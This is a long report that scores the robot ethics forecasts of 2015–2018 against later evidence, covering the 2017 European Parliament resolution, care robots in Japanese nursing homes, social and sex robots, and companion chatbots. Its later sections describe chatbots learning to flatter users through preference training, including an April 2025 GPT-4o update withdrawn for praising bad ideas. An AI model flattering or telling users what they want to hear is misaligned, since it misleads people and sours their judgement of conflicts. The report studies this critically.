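# What the robot ethics debate of 2015–2018 anticipated and missed about today's AI

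## The robot ethics agenda of 2015–2018 and how to score it

Robot ethics is the study of the moral and legal questions raised by how people build, use and treat robots. Engineers and philosophers have worked on these questions under that name since the early 2000s, mostly without an audience outside universities. That audience grew between about 2015 and 2018, when the European Parliament, a committee of British MPs, the White House, UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE all published on the subject. They and the academics and campaigners involved settled on a fairly stable set of worries: robots that look after old people, people who grow attached to machines, self-driving cars that must choose whom to endanger, legal status for robots, mass unemployment, and weapons that pick their own targets.

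Most of these authors deliberately wrote about machines that few people had yet encountered. In the early 2000s, ethicists of technology mainly studied products already in wide use. Over the following decade, they turned to emerging technologies and developed methods for anticipating consequences, while research funders increasingly expected ethicists' work to contribute to policy. Anyone who wants to shape policy before a technology arrives has to make forecasts, whether explicitly or implicitly. As of December 2026, many of these authors' forecasts can be checked.

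### Who wrote the agenda

Three law professors, Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr, founded We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy that first met in 2012. The journalist Wendy Grossman, looking back in her column net.wars, describes how its discussion began with largely imaginary robots and moved towards real ones as they appeared on the streets. Calo also served on the 17-member panel that wrote the 2016 Stanford report, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

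Some of the campaigners were also academics. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in December 2015 to press for accountability in how companies design and sell robots. Sharkey was also a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons. The foundation wrote for legislators as well as the public, and the US congressman Dan Donovan drew on its 2017 report about sex robots for a bill against child sex dolls.

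Legislators went to the same people for advice. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists written evidence from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, and from four organisations concerned with large-scale risks, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June records testimony from Michael Osborne, co-author of a much-quoted estimate of how many American jobs computers could take over.

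These links affect how much weight to put on agreement. When several official documents raise the same concern, several groups may have reached it separately, or the documents may only be repeating one argument.

The first of the main documents was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was the opening report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which plans a new assessment about every five years for a century. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), the report's panel looked back 15 years and forward 15 in eight areas of North American city life, from transport to entertainment. It left out military uses and deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

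The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) followed in October. It covered privacy, accountability and liability, and proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the field, as HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016) notes. The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was too soon for sector-wide regulation but wanted scrutiny to begin immediately, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

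In the same month, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a research strategy. In December it added a report on automation and the economy. Grosz and Stone credit the Stanford study with helping to shape the White House workshops and the resulting reports.

In 2017, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, COMEST, published a report on robotics ethics. The commission distinguished robots whose programs fix their behaviour from robots that learn and are therefore harder to predict. IEEE released drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment in December 2016 and December 2017. The drafts, written by volunteers, covered topics from personal data to autonomous weapons.

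### The 2017 resolution

The fullest single list of concerns is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. It grew out of a report by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, for the Committee on Legal Affairs, and six other committees gave opinions. The resolution has 35 recitals giving the reasons for acting, 68 numbered paragraphs of requests, and an annex sketching the law that Parliament wanted.

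The numbered paragraphs cover research funding, ethical principles, a possible European agency for robotics and AI, data protection, safety testing, self-driving vehicles, drones, care robots (robots that assist, monitor or keep company with older, ill or disabled people), surgical robots, implants and prostheses, skills and jobs, energy use, and liability. Parliament warned that replacing human carers with robots "could dehumanise caring practices", and it asked for special attention to emotional attachment among children, older people and people with disabilities. It said it should always be possible to give the reasons for any AI-aided decision that substantially affects someone's life. Its list of liability options included making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused.

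The annex adds a common definition of smart robots, a register of advanced ones, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It ends with a Charter on Robotics, which contains a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two model "licences". Under the designers' licence, robots should have kill switches and be identifiable as robots when they deal with people. The users' licence forbids modifying a robot into a weapon.

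Two of the best-known concerns of the period are nearly or wholly missing. The paragraphs on cars cover insurance, infrastructure, employment and the time a driver needs to take back control, but not the crash dilemma, in which a self-driving car cannot avoid all harm and must choose whom to endanger. Autonomous weapons fall outside a text on civil uses, apart from that clause in the users' licence and a paragraph on export controls. For both subjects, evidence of what people feared has to come from other sources, mainly academic papers and campaign literature.

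Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", or up to between 2027 and 2032. The Commission normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to request a proposal. *Do robots have rights?*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, points out that the Commission may refuse but must then give its reasons. The resolution therefore created no duty for any manufacturer or user of robots.

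Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017, in Polish), show that the vote on the whole resolution was 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives the same figures. The online summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* instead gives 451, 138 and 20, and the tracking site Parltrack repeats those figures. They come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about holding manufacturers, owners and others strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

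### Five questions for every concern

A fair comparison requires asking the same questions about every concern. Otherwise it is easy to praise one warning for getting the general direction right and fault another for missing a date. AI100 similarly returns to the same standing questions every five years. The five questions for the robot ethics agenda distinguish the main ways a warning can be right or wrong.

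1. Did the harm occur? The evidence has to show people worse off. Sales figures and public anxiety do not count.
2. Did it occur through the technology named? At We Robot, Grossman reports, Lael Odhner called a robot "a literary device we use to voice our discomfort with technology". If Odhner is right, a writer may identify a real danger and attach it to the wrong machine.
3. Did it occur when expected? This needs a date, or at least a period, in the original text.
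4. Did it occur in proportion to the attention it got? Attention has no agreed unit. A rough measure is how many of the main documents raise the concern, and how prominently, compared with other concerns.
5. Did the proposed remedy fit? The test is whether the law, code or design rule, as its authors wrote it, would have reduced the harm in the form the harm actually took. Whether anyone adopted the remedy is a separate matter.

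The possible answers are yes, partly, no and cannot tell. Adding them into a single score would hide which part of a warning failed.

Many of the warnings need one further step because they are conditional, with the form "if this technology is widely used, this harm will follow". The technology may not become widely used, or it may be widely used without the harm following. For example, if hardly any care homes replace staff with robots, the absence of dehumanised care is not evidence for or against Parliament's remark about it.

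The chance that a technology causes a given harm is the chance that people come to use it widely, multiplied by the chance of the harm if they do. If someone estimates the first at 10% and the second at 80%, the implied risk is 8%. A legislator who hears only the 80% will prepare for a risk ten times too large. The resolution and its annex give neither probability for any harm, so a later reader has to check whether the technology came into wide use and, if it did, whether the harm followed.

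To see how the scoring works, suppose that in 2016 a city council published a 60-page report on new technology. The council warned that if delivery robots became common on pavements, they would be injuring blind pedestrians by 2021. It devoted 20 pages to this risk and proposed that every robot carry a bell. By 2026 the city has almost no delivery robots. Since 2019, rental scooters left lying on the pavement have injured about a dozen blind people a year. Parcel vans, which the report covered in one page, injure 300 people a year.

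| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | Yes | Objects on the pavement injure blind pedestrians. |
| Through the technology named? | No | The objects are scooters. |
| When expected? | Yes | The injuries began in 2019, before the 2021 date. |
| In proportion to attention? | No | A third of the report went to a dozen injuries a year, and one page to 300. |
| Did the remedy fit? | No | A bell on a robot does nothing about a parked scooter. |

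The conditional claim about robots remains untested because the robots never became common. The council deserves some credit for seeing that new objects on the pavement put blind pedestrians at risk, but not for predicting robot injuries.

If the robots had instead become common and hurt nobody, the council might simply have been wrong. Or it might have read its own report and limited the robots to walking pace. In that case the warning was self-defeating, meaning that it looks false later because people acted on it and prevented the harm. A neighbouring city with the same robots and no speed limit would help to show which explanation is right. If blind pedestrians were hurt there, the warning probably prevented injuries in the first city.

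Defenders of a failed forecast can always claim that its warning helped prevent the harm, so the claim needs evidence. There must be evidence that someone acted before the harm could occur, at least partly because of the warning, and that the action could have prevented it. Ideally, there is also a comparison with a place or period in which nobody acted. Without any such evidence, the more cautious conclusion is that the forecast was wrong or remains untested.

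Hindsight bias can also distort the scoring. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments published in 1975. He gave participants an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who had read how the war ended gave that ending a higher prior likelihood than participants who had not.

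Hindsight can make old texts about robots seem more prescient than they were. One recital of the 2017 resolution notes that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. After the AI progress of 2026 that line can look like foresight, but it names no date, mechanism or harm, and a legislator in 2017 could have done very little with it. Hindsight can also make a text seem worse than it was, when a reader who has used chatbots for years assumes that any competent panel in 2016 would have seen them coming. The best protection is to establish what a sentence claimed, in the terms of its own year, before looking at what happened.

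### Missing dates and the choice of texts

The third question, on timing, most often has no answer, because the forecasts give no date by which they could be judged false. The 2017 resolution contains two dated forecasts, a possible shortage of up to 825,000 computing professionals by 2020 and a Europe in which more than 20% of people are 65 or older by 2025, but neither is about harm from robots. Parliament used "10 to 15 years" for the period the law should cover, and did not predict that any particular harm would arrive within it. Elsewhere the resolution uses phrases such as "in the long run" and "ultimately". The Stanford panel's language was similar. Grosz and Stone quote its view that self-driving transport may "soon be commonplace" and its expectation that AI would replace tasks rather than jobs "in the near term".

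Most predictions that came with a deadline have not yet reached it. The Stanford study covers the years to 2030, and Parliament's period ends in 2027 at the earliest. A predicted harm that has already occurred counts as on time, while one that has not may still occur before the deadline. Scores from December 2026 will therefore make the agenda's timing look slightly better than it was, unless the undecided cases stay in the count as undecided.

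The choice of texts may matter even more. A reader who took only the Stanford report and the 2017 resolution would conclude that the period produced almost nothing on autonomous weapons, although campaigners and the IEEE were writing about them. AI100, which produced the Stanford report, has since widened its scope. A notice alongside Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes the project's third report as running "from battlefield targeting to synthetic media".

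The same politicians can look more or less far-sighted depending on which version of a document a reader scores. Delvaux's committee had asked for a broad debate on new models of employment, including a possible basic income. The full Parliament deleted that passage by 328 votes to 286, with 8 abstentions, according to the minutes, and Delvaux complained afterwards that the majority had refused to consider possible damage to the job market. The adopted text therefore shows less alarm about jobs than the committee's draft.

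Retrospectives tend to select the predictions that came true. Grossman's column credits the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish with correctly predicting in 2016 that people working alongside automated systems would take the blame when those systems failed. It lists no incorrect forecasts from the same conferences, though there must have been some.

Fixing a rule in advance limits favouritism, though no selection of texts is neutral. A concern belongs to the agenda if, by the end of 2018, one of the main documents had raised it or academics or campaigners had put it before the public or legislators. This report scores each concern as it was originally stated, including the parts that now look odd. A remark that appears once, in a subordinate clause, earns less credit than a concern with its own heading and a proposed remedy. Care robots are an easy place to start, since Parliament gave them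 a heading, warned about them and said what should happen instead.

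## Care robots for older people

The best-known argument against care robots is a decade older than the 2017 resolution. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, pointed out that older people get company from staff employed to do other work. An isolated person may look forward to seeing the cleaner, and a robot that cleaned the floor perfectly would take that visit away. The Sparrows, a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, expected economic pressure to turn any labour saved into fewer staff, so residents could end up lonelier even if every robot worked as intended.

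They also thought this future was some way off. Robots that lift, bathe and fetch were "exceedingly unlikely" to play a significant role in aged care in the near-to-medium future, they wrote, although cleaning robots might be good enough within two decades. Their paper therefore warned about what would happen if this future arrived and gave a rough idea, without numbers, of how likely it was. Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in 2016 in *Robots in aged care*. He accepted that pessimism about robots' abilities might prove wrong, but argued that an old age spent entirely in their care would still be bad, because robots cannot give people respect or recognition.

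*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) lists six concerns, starting with loss of human contact. The others are feeling like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception, and how far a frail person should control a robot. The paper supports the first concern with medical research, including a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier participants were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This correlation doesn't establish that loneliness causes the disease, because early dementia can also make people withdraw.

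The Sharkeys were more hopeful than the Sparrows, partly because they looked at how people already treat older patients. They quoted a woman whose husband had spent an hour and a half in a hospital bed asking for a bottle to urinate in. A nurse told her not to worry because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that came when he called could have taken him to the toilet, and the Sharkeys thought some people might prefer a machine for that kind of help.

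The European Parliament warned that robots could dehumanise care, but said in the same paragraph that they could take over automated tasks and leave carers more time for diagnosis and planning treatment. It added that care would still need people, and elsewhere it asked developers to complement human abilities instead of replacing them. Parliament did not say what a care home should do with the hours it saved, which is what the Sparrows and the optimists disagree about.

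In work published from 2012 onwards, Aimee van Wynsberghe, co-founder of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, asked designers to work out what good care involves before building a robot. They were to start from a particular task in a particular place, such as lifting a patient on a hospital ward. She borrowed four criteria for good care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and responding to how the person reacts. A robot that lifts a patient by itself may be competent, but the carer may not be close enough to notice a wince. A carer wearing a powered suit still has their hands on the patient, and the suit protects their back.

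### What Japanese care homes bought

Japan has invested in care robots for longer than almost any other country, and its officials were once very optimistic about them. According to the Sharkeys, a trade ministry official spoke in 2009 of robot nurses serving older people within five years. From 2013, two ministries subsidised companies to develop devices for tasks such as lifting and communication. From 2015, the central government also gave Japan's 47 prefectures money they could use to help care homes buy these devices.

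A typical Japanese subsidy in 2017 covered half the price of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). A care home buying a million-yen lifting machine would still have had to pay 900,000 yen, so the scheme suited cheap devices better than expensive ones. By 2019, 43 prefectures offered a subsidy. The government was trying to fill a gap that it had forecast at about 380,000 care workers by 2025 and now forecasts at 570,000 by 2040.

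In the 2017 survey that the economists analysed, 26% of 857 nursing homes had at least one robot.

| Type of robot | Share of nursing homes with one, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (alerts staff when a resident leaves the bed or falls) | 14.9% |
| Lifting aid that the carer wears | 4.7% |
| Lifting aid that the carer does not wear | 3.3% |
| Bathing support | 2.9% |
| Communication (comfort and conversation) | 2.8% |
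| Toileting support | 0.5% |

The typical care robot was a bed monitor. Very few homes had a machine for the intimate work that most worried the ethicists.

Later figures are similar, though they cover slightly different places. Tosaka, Funada and Goto (2026) pooled three years of surveys from around 2020 to 2022 and found that 1,250 of 4,688 residential providers (26.7%) had some kind of care robot. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care facilities, the share was only about 10%, probably because the survey also counted day centres and home-care agencies. Kato's *Determinants of Employing Foreign Workers and Introducing Robots* (2025) uses 2019 data on more than 8,000 care offices, many of which reported that they could not afford robots.

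Care robots were "relatively common" in Japan by 2026, but few other countries had adopted them widely, according to Eggleston and colleagues. *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities* reports that nearly half of facilities in Taiwan have "smart care" technology or plan to get it within a year, but that category includes health-management software and remote monitoring of vital signs. *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) reports that most of the nursing assistants interviewed at five facilities in Sichuan, China, had no direct or sustained experience of care robots.

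### Three robots in a home near Tokyo

Surveys don't distinguish between a robot in daily use and one kept in a cupboard. The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with the engineers running Japan's state Robot Care Project, then seven months in a care home he calls Sakura, in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a furry robot seal; and Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that led recreation sessions. It adopted none of them. According to Anne Allison's review of Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the director's reason was that they did not save enough staff time.

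Hug should have been the easiest to accept. More than 80% of the care workers had back pain, Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, yet they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the others. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Some residents did not mind the robots, and some enjoyed Paro in particular. (Whether it is right to encourage that kind of affection is a separate dispute.)

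Wright also found that the robots created extra work. Staff had to fetch them, clean them, update them and put them away, which left less time for talking to residents. The engineers had developed the robots with very little contact with the people who would use them. Staff accepted other technology. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody minded giving up the hoovering. This complicates the Sparrows' argument, which used cleaning as an example of work with hidden social value.

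Six-week trials in one home are too limited to show how carers would feel about a machine they had learned to use well. Japanese researchers studied Hug in a facility that had used it for more than two years, and found that carers had lower heart rates during transfers and communicated more with residents. Some of the distance that Wright observed may therefore have come from inexperience. More practice probably wouldn't remove the objection to treating people like luggage.

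### Did robots replace carers?

For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), the economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. Robots and staff tended to increase together. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and that doubling this number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. The extra staff were mostly "non-regular", with flexible, often part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Lee told Engineers Ireland that demand for more experienced workers fell.

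Residents seemed to do better on some measures in nursing homes with robots. These homes restrained people less often, and ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) also reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are all correlations, and well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to care for residents properly.

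Eggleston and colleagues used the 2017 data to try to estimate how robots affect staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots is misleading, because some homes may buy robots when they cannot find staff, and their short staffing would then look like an effect of the robots. The study therefore used differences in prefectures' subsidy plans, which homes do not choose. Prefectures planned to subsidise between zero and 1.16 robots per nursing home, and labour markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies. If subsidies affect staffing only by getting homes to buy robots, researchers can use them in place of an experiment, as what economists call an instrumental variable.

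The calculation divides the difference in staffing by the difference in robot adoption. Suppose that 30% of homes have a robot in prefectures with generous subsidies and 20% elsewhere, and that homes in the generous prefectures have 2% more staff on average. The subsidy led only one home in ten to buy a robot, so those homes must account for the whole difference in staffing. The estimated effect of a robot on those homes is 2% divided by 0.10, or 20% more staff.

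In the real data, a plain comparison showed that adopters had 3% to 8% more staff. By the subsidy method, they had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The entire increase was in non-regular jobs. The survey did not record hours, so two part-timers may have replaced one full-timer, and the economists accept that total care time may not have changed.

A 28% increase would mean about 12 extra care workers in a home with the average of 42, which is hard to believe when the usual purchase was a bed monitor. The division also magnifies any small difference between prefectures that is unrelated to robots. The result is better evidence that robots did not replace workers on a large scale than that they caused a hiring boom.

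A cleaner comparison, based on a lottery, found the opposite. In 2021 one metropolitan prefecture drew lots for its robot subsidies. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* (2026) compared 72 facilities that won with 128 that lost. In the first year, the winners lost an average of 1.11 care workers relative to the losers (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.20). The gap narrowed in 2022 and 2023 and did not clearly last, and weekly hours hardly changed. Because the study compared eligibility for a subsidy and not actual use, the effect of using a robot could be larger.

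Residents can get less company even if no staff lose their jobs. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced their visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits are an improvement for residents who would rather sleep, but for those who were glad of the visits, they are the loss that the Sparrows described. Lee and colleagues found that carers' effort moved towards "human touch" tasks, which supports Parliament's hope, but this shift does not guarantee more time with each resident.

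### Why lifting, washing and dressing are hard for a machine

The homes bought monitors partly because nobody could sell them a robot that did the physical work. Lifting a person safely is hard, even though it looks like the simplest part of that work. Holding up a 60 kg person takes about 590 newtons of force, all of it applied through the skin. If padded arms spread the load over a tenth of a square metre, the average pressure is about 6 kilopascals. If the person slips and only a fifth of that area still carries weight, the pressure is five times as high, on skin that may tear and over bones that may be brittle.

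The robot must also avoid tipping over. If it holds a 60 kg person half a metre in front of its front wheels and its own centre of mass is a quarter of a metre behind them, it has to weigh at least 120 kg, because 60 × 0.5 = 120 × 0.25. Robear, a bear-faced lifting prototype from the research centre Riken, weighed 140 kg. The Sparrows noted that a machine of that size can crush someone. Factories keep people away from industrial robots for the same reason. Riken's engineers gave Robear better touch sensors for a softer grip, according to TechCentral.ie's *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch* (2015).

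Touch matters because bodies are soft and move. A factory robot can pick up a thousand identical car doors by repeating one movement, but a person bends at many joints, slides around inside their clothes, and may stiffen or grab at something when frightened. A robot lifting someone has to work out where the weight is and correct its grip before the person falls. To wash and dress people, it also has to cope with water, slippery skin, places a camera cannot see, and cloth that folds unpredictably. If a sleeve catches on a thumb, pulling harder could hurt the person, particularly if they have a stiff shoulder.

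Ordinary bedrooms are also difficult for care robots, because rugs, cables, a walking frame or a visitor may be in the way. In Asia Times (2026), Giulia De Togni, a researcher at Edinburgh, described watching a humanoid robot lift a mannequin from a bed in a Tokyo laboratory. Engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. At many of the tests De Togni observed, engineers had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and in some cases a person was controlling the robot remotely.

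The manufacturer also has to show that the machine is safe. Engineers usually protect people from robots by keeping the two apart or by limiting how hard the robot can push, but neither method works in the usual way for a robot that holds someone up. ISO 13482, a 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce them. This is manageable for a lift with a few fixed movements and a carer at the controls, but much harder for a robot that plans its own movements, because nobody can test every combination of body, posture, bed and clothing.

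In January 2018, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist from the Stanford panel, predicted that no robot would be able to help older people physically with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he counted the prediction as correct 18 months before 2028. He knew of no demonstration that worked "again and again" for even one of the tasks, and now expects such a robot much later than 2028. He wrote that he had been too optimistic in thinking that funders would pay for the basic research.

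Carers wear or operate the lifting aids used in Japanese homes, so these devices do not contradict Brooks if he meant robots that do the job themselves. His judgement carries some weight because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, since it would be equally correct if such robots arrived in 2028 or in 2060.

### Scoring the concern

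Parliament warned that robots would displace carers and that older people would go without human contact. Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the other.

| Question | Robots will displace carers | Care will lack human contact |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | No, or barely | Partly |
| Through the technology named? | No | No |
| When expected? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
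| In proportion to attention? | No | No |
| Did the remedy fit? | Cannot tell | No |

The worst displacement result comes from the lottery, where facilities temporarily lost about one care worker each. The claim that care becomes less humane once robots take over remains mostly untested, because robots have not taken over. The Sparrows rightly doubted in 2006 that they soon would, when promoters were much more confident. There is little sign that the ethicists' warnings held the robots back. Price, unreliable technology and extra work mostly explain why robots have not taken over, and the carers at Sakura objected based on their own sense of good care.

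Lack of human contact is a real problem, but its main cause is a shortage of care workers rather than robots. The man who waited an hour and a half for a bottle was in a hospital staffed by people, years before the resolution. Japan's forecast gap of 570,000 care workers is a far greater threat to conversation than its bed monitors. Neither claim included a date. The table's entry is "partly" because there is little data on whether contact has fallen.

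Parliament did not mention a shortage of carers in either of its paragraphs on care robots, and its principle that robots should complement people would not have provided more carers. Van Wynsberghe's method, and the Sparrows' proposal to ask older people what they want before building anything, fit a smaller problem fairly well: how to build robots that people want to use. They might have kept the Robot Care Project from developing a lifting machine that the carers at Sakura did not want to use, even though most of them had bad backs.

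## Emotional attachment, from social robots to chatbots

Some residents of the home near Tokyo grew fond of Paro, the robot seal. Robert Sparrow had objected to this kind of affection in 2002, when the best-known robot pets were dogs. He argued that people benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they mistakenly believe it cares about them, and that nobody should encourage this mistake. One reply is that people cry at films without believing the characters are real, so the owner of a robot dog could enjoy its company while knowing it is a machine. That reply is weaker for a small child or someone with dementia, who may not be able to keep that in mind.

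Early rules therefore paid particular attention to vulnerable people. In 2010 a group of British researchers drew up five principles for robotics. One was that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.

The European Parliament took a similar position in 2017, but its request for special attention to attachment in vulnerable groups took up only half a sentence in a paragraph on general principles. Parliament mentioned a "serious emotional or physical impact" without saying what it would be or how a robot would cause it, and elsewhere it listed companionship among the uses of care robots. It also wanted the EU's definition of a smart robot to include "at least a minor physical support", which probably would have excluded a program on someone's phone.

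### The dispute over sex robots

In September 2015, Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist at De Montfort University, and the Swedish researcher Erik Billing launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Richardson was responding to David Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), which used paid sex as a model for what people might want from a machine. She argued that in prostitution the buyer can ignore what the seller feels. A robot has no feelings, so in her view its owner gets used to sex in which only one person matters, and may then treat women and children the same way.

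The last step is the weakest, because it is a claim about psychology that nobody had tested. Levy expected sex robots to do good by comforting people without partners. He also thought people would be marrying robots by about 2050, and few others in this debate gave dates for their predictions.

In a 2017 report, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics examined, among other questions, whether sex robots would isolate their owners, help in therapy or reduce sex crimes. Experts disagreed on all of these, and there was hardly any data because hardly anyone owned such a robot. The sharpest disagreement was over childlike robots, which a few people had suggested as a treatment for paedophiles and others thought would encourage abuse.

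### What happened to the robots

The social robots of the period (physical robots designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression) mostly failed as products. SoftBank began selling Pepper, the humanoid that Sakura later tried, to Japanese households in 2015 and stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000 units.

Jibo, a tabletop robot from a company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, reached its first buyers in 2017 at about $900. The company ran out of money the next year. In 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers would soon shut down, and some owners described grief. Moxie, a robot friend for young children, went on sale in 2020. When its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working, parents posted videos of their children crying.

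These owners were attached to their robots, as Parliament had expected, but their distress came from a company going out of business. Parliament had proposed a remedy for this only for medical devices. Manufacturers would deposit their designs and source code with independent bodies, which could keep prostheses and other vital appliances working if the supplier stopped supporting them. Nobody suggested doing the same for children's companion robots. Embodied eventually released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers.

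Sex robots sold even less well. The best known, Harmony, was a talking, blinking head on a doll's body that could not walk, and it cost thousands of dollars. From 2017 its makers also sold Harmony's personality as a phone app that worked without the doll.

### Why people become attached to a chatbot

A companion chatbot is a text or voice program, with no body, that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Anyone writing about emotional attachment in 2017 could have known about three earlier or current examples. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, in China in 2014, and it soon had millions of users. Replika, an app that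 offered users an AI friend, came out in 2017.

The big change came with large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in November 2021 to let people talk to characters created mostly by other users. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

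A large language model receives the conversation so far each time it replies, so it can refer back to a user's words, jokes and worries. Many chatbots also save notes about earlier conversations and add them to the text the model receives, so a user who mentioned a difficult exam on Monday may get a question about it on Thursday. A chatbot is also available at any hour and has no problems of its own to discuss. Pepper could do little of this, and a phone app costs far less than a robot.

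Chatbots also tend to flatter people, partly because of how developers train them. Developers typically show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They then build a scoring model that predicts those choices, and adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly. If people prefer replies that say they are right, the chatbot becomes more likely to tell them so.

This training can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. Developers choose the number β, and a higher value keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 10, or about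 58, and the chatbot gives the flattering reply 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this limit, and developers can add other scores that penalise flattery.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

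Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering replies higher, so a company that trains on its users' ratings has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

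### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

The best-known trial comes from OpenAI and MIT. Fang (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports that 981 people took part for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers divided them into nine groups of about 109 people, each with one chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a second paper on the same trial, adds that participants received $100 each and that the researchers registered their questions in advance.

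Across every type of voice and conversation, the people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent chatting, and lonely people may chat more. They did randomly assign the voice and the topic, so the study can show the effects of those, which were small or mixed. Talking about personal matters made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so people who use a chatbot for practical tasks may be at risk too.

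Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. In a smaller trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano at Princeton asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives.

Some studies find benefits. In one of the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on the same OpenAI model. One was a caring companion, one was a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and one could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The companion reduced loneliness most, largely because people felt heard. In another experiment, talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as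 talking to a stranger. These experiments measured how people felt just after a chat, so they don't rule out harm to someone who chats for five hours a day.

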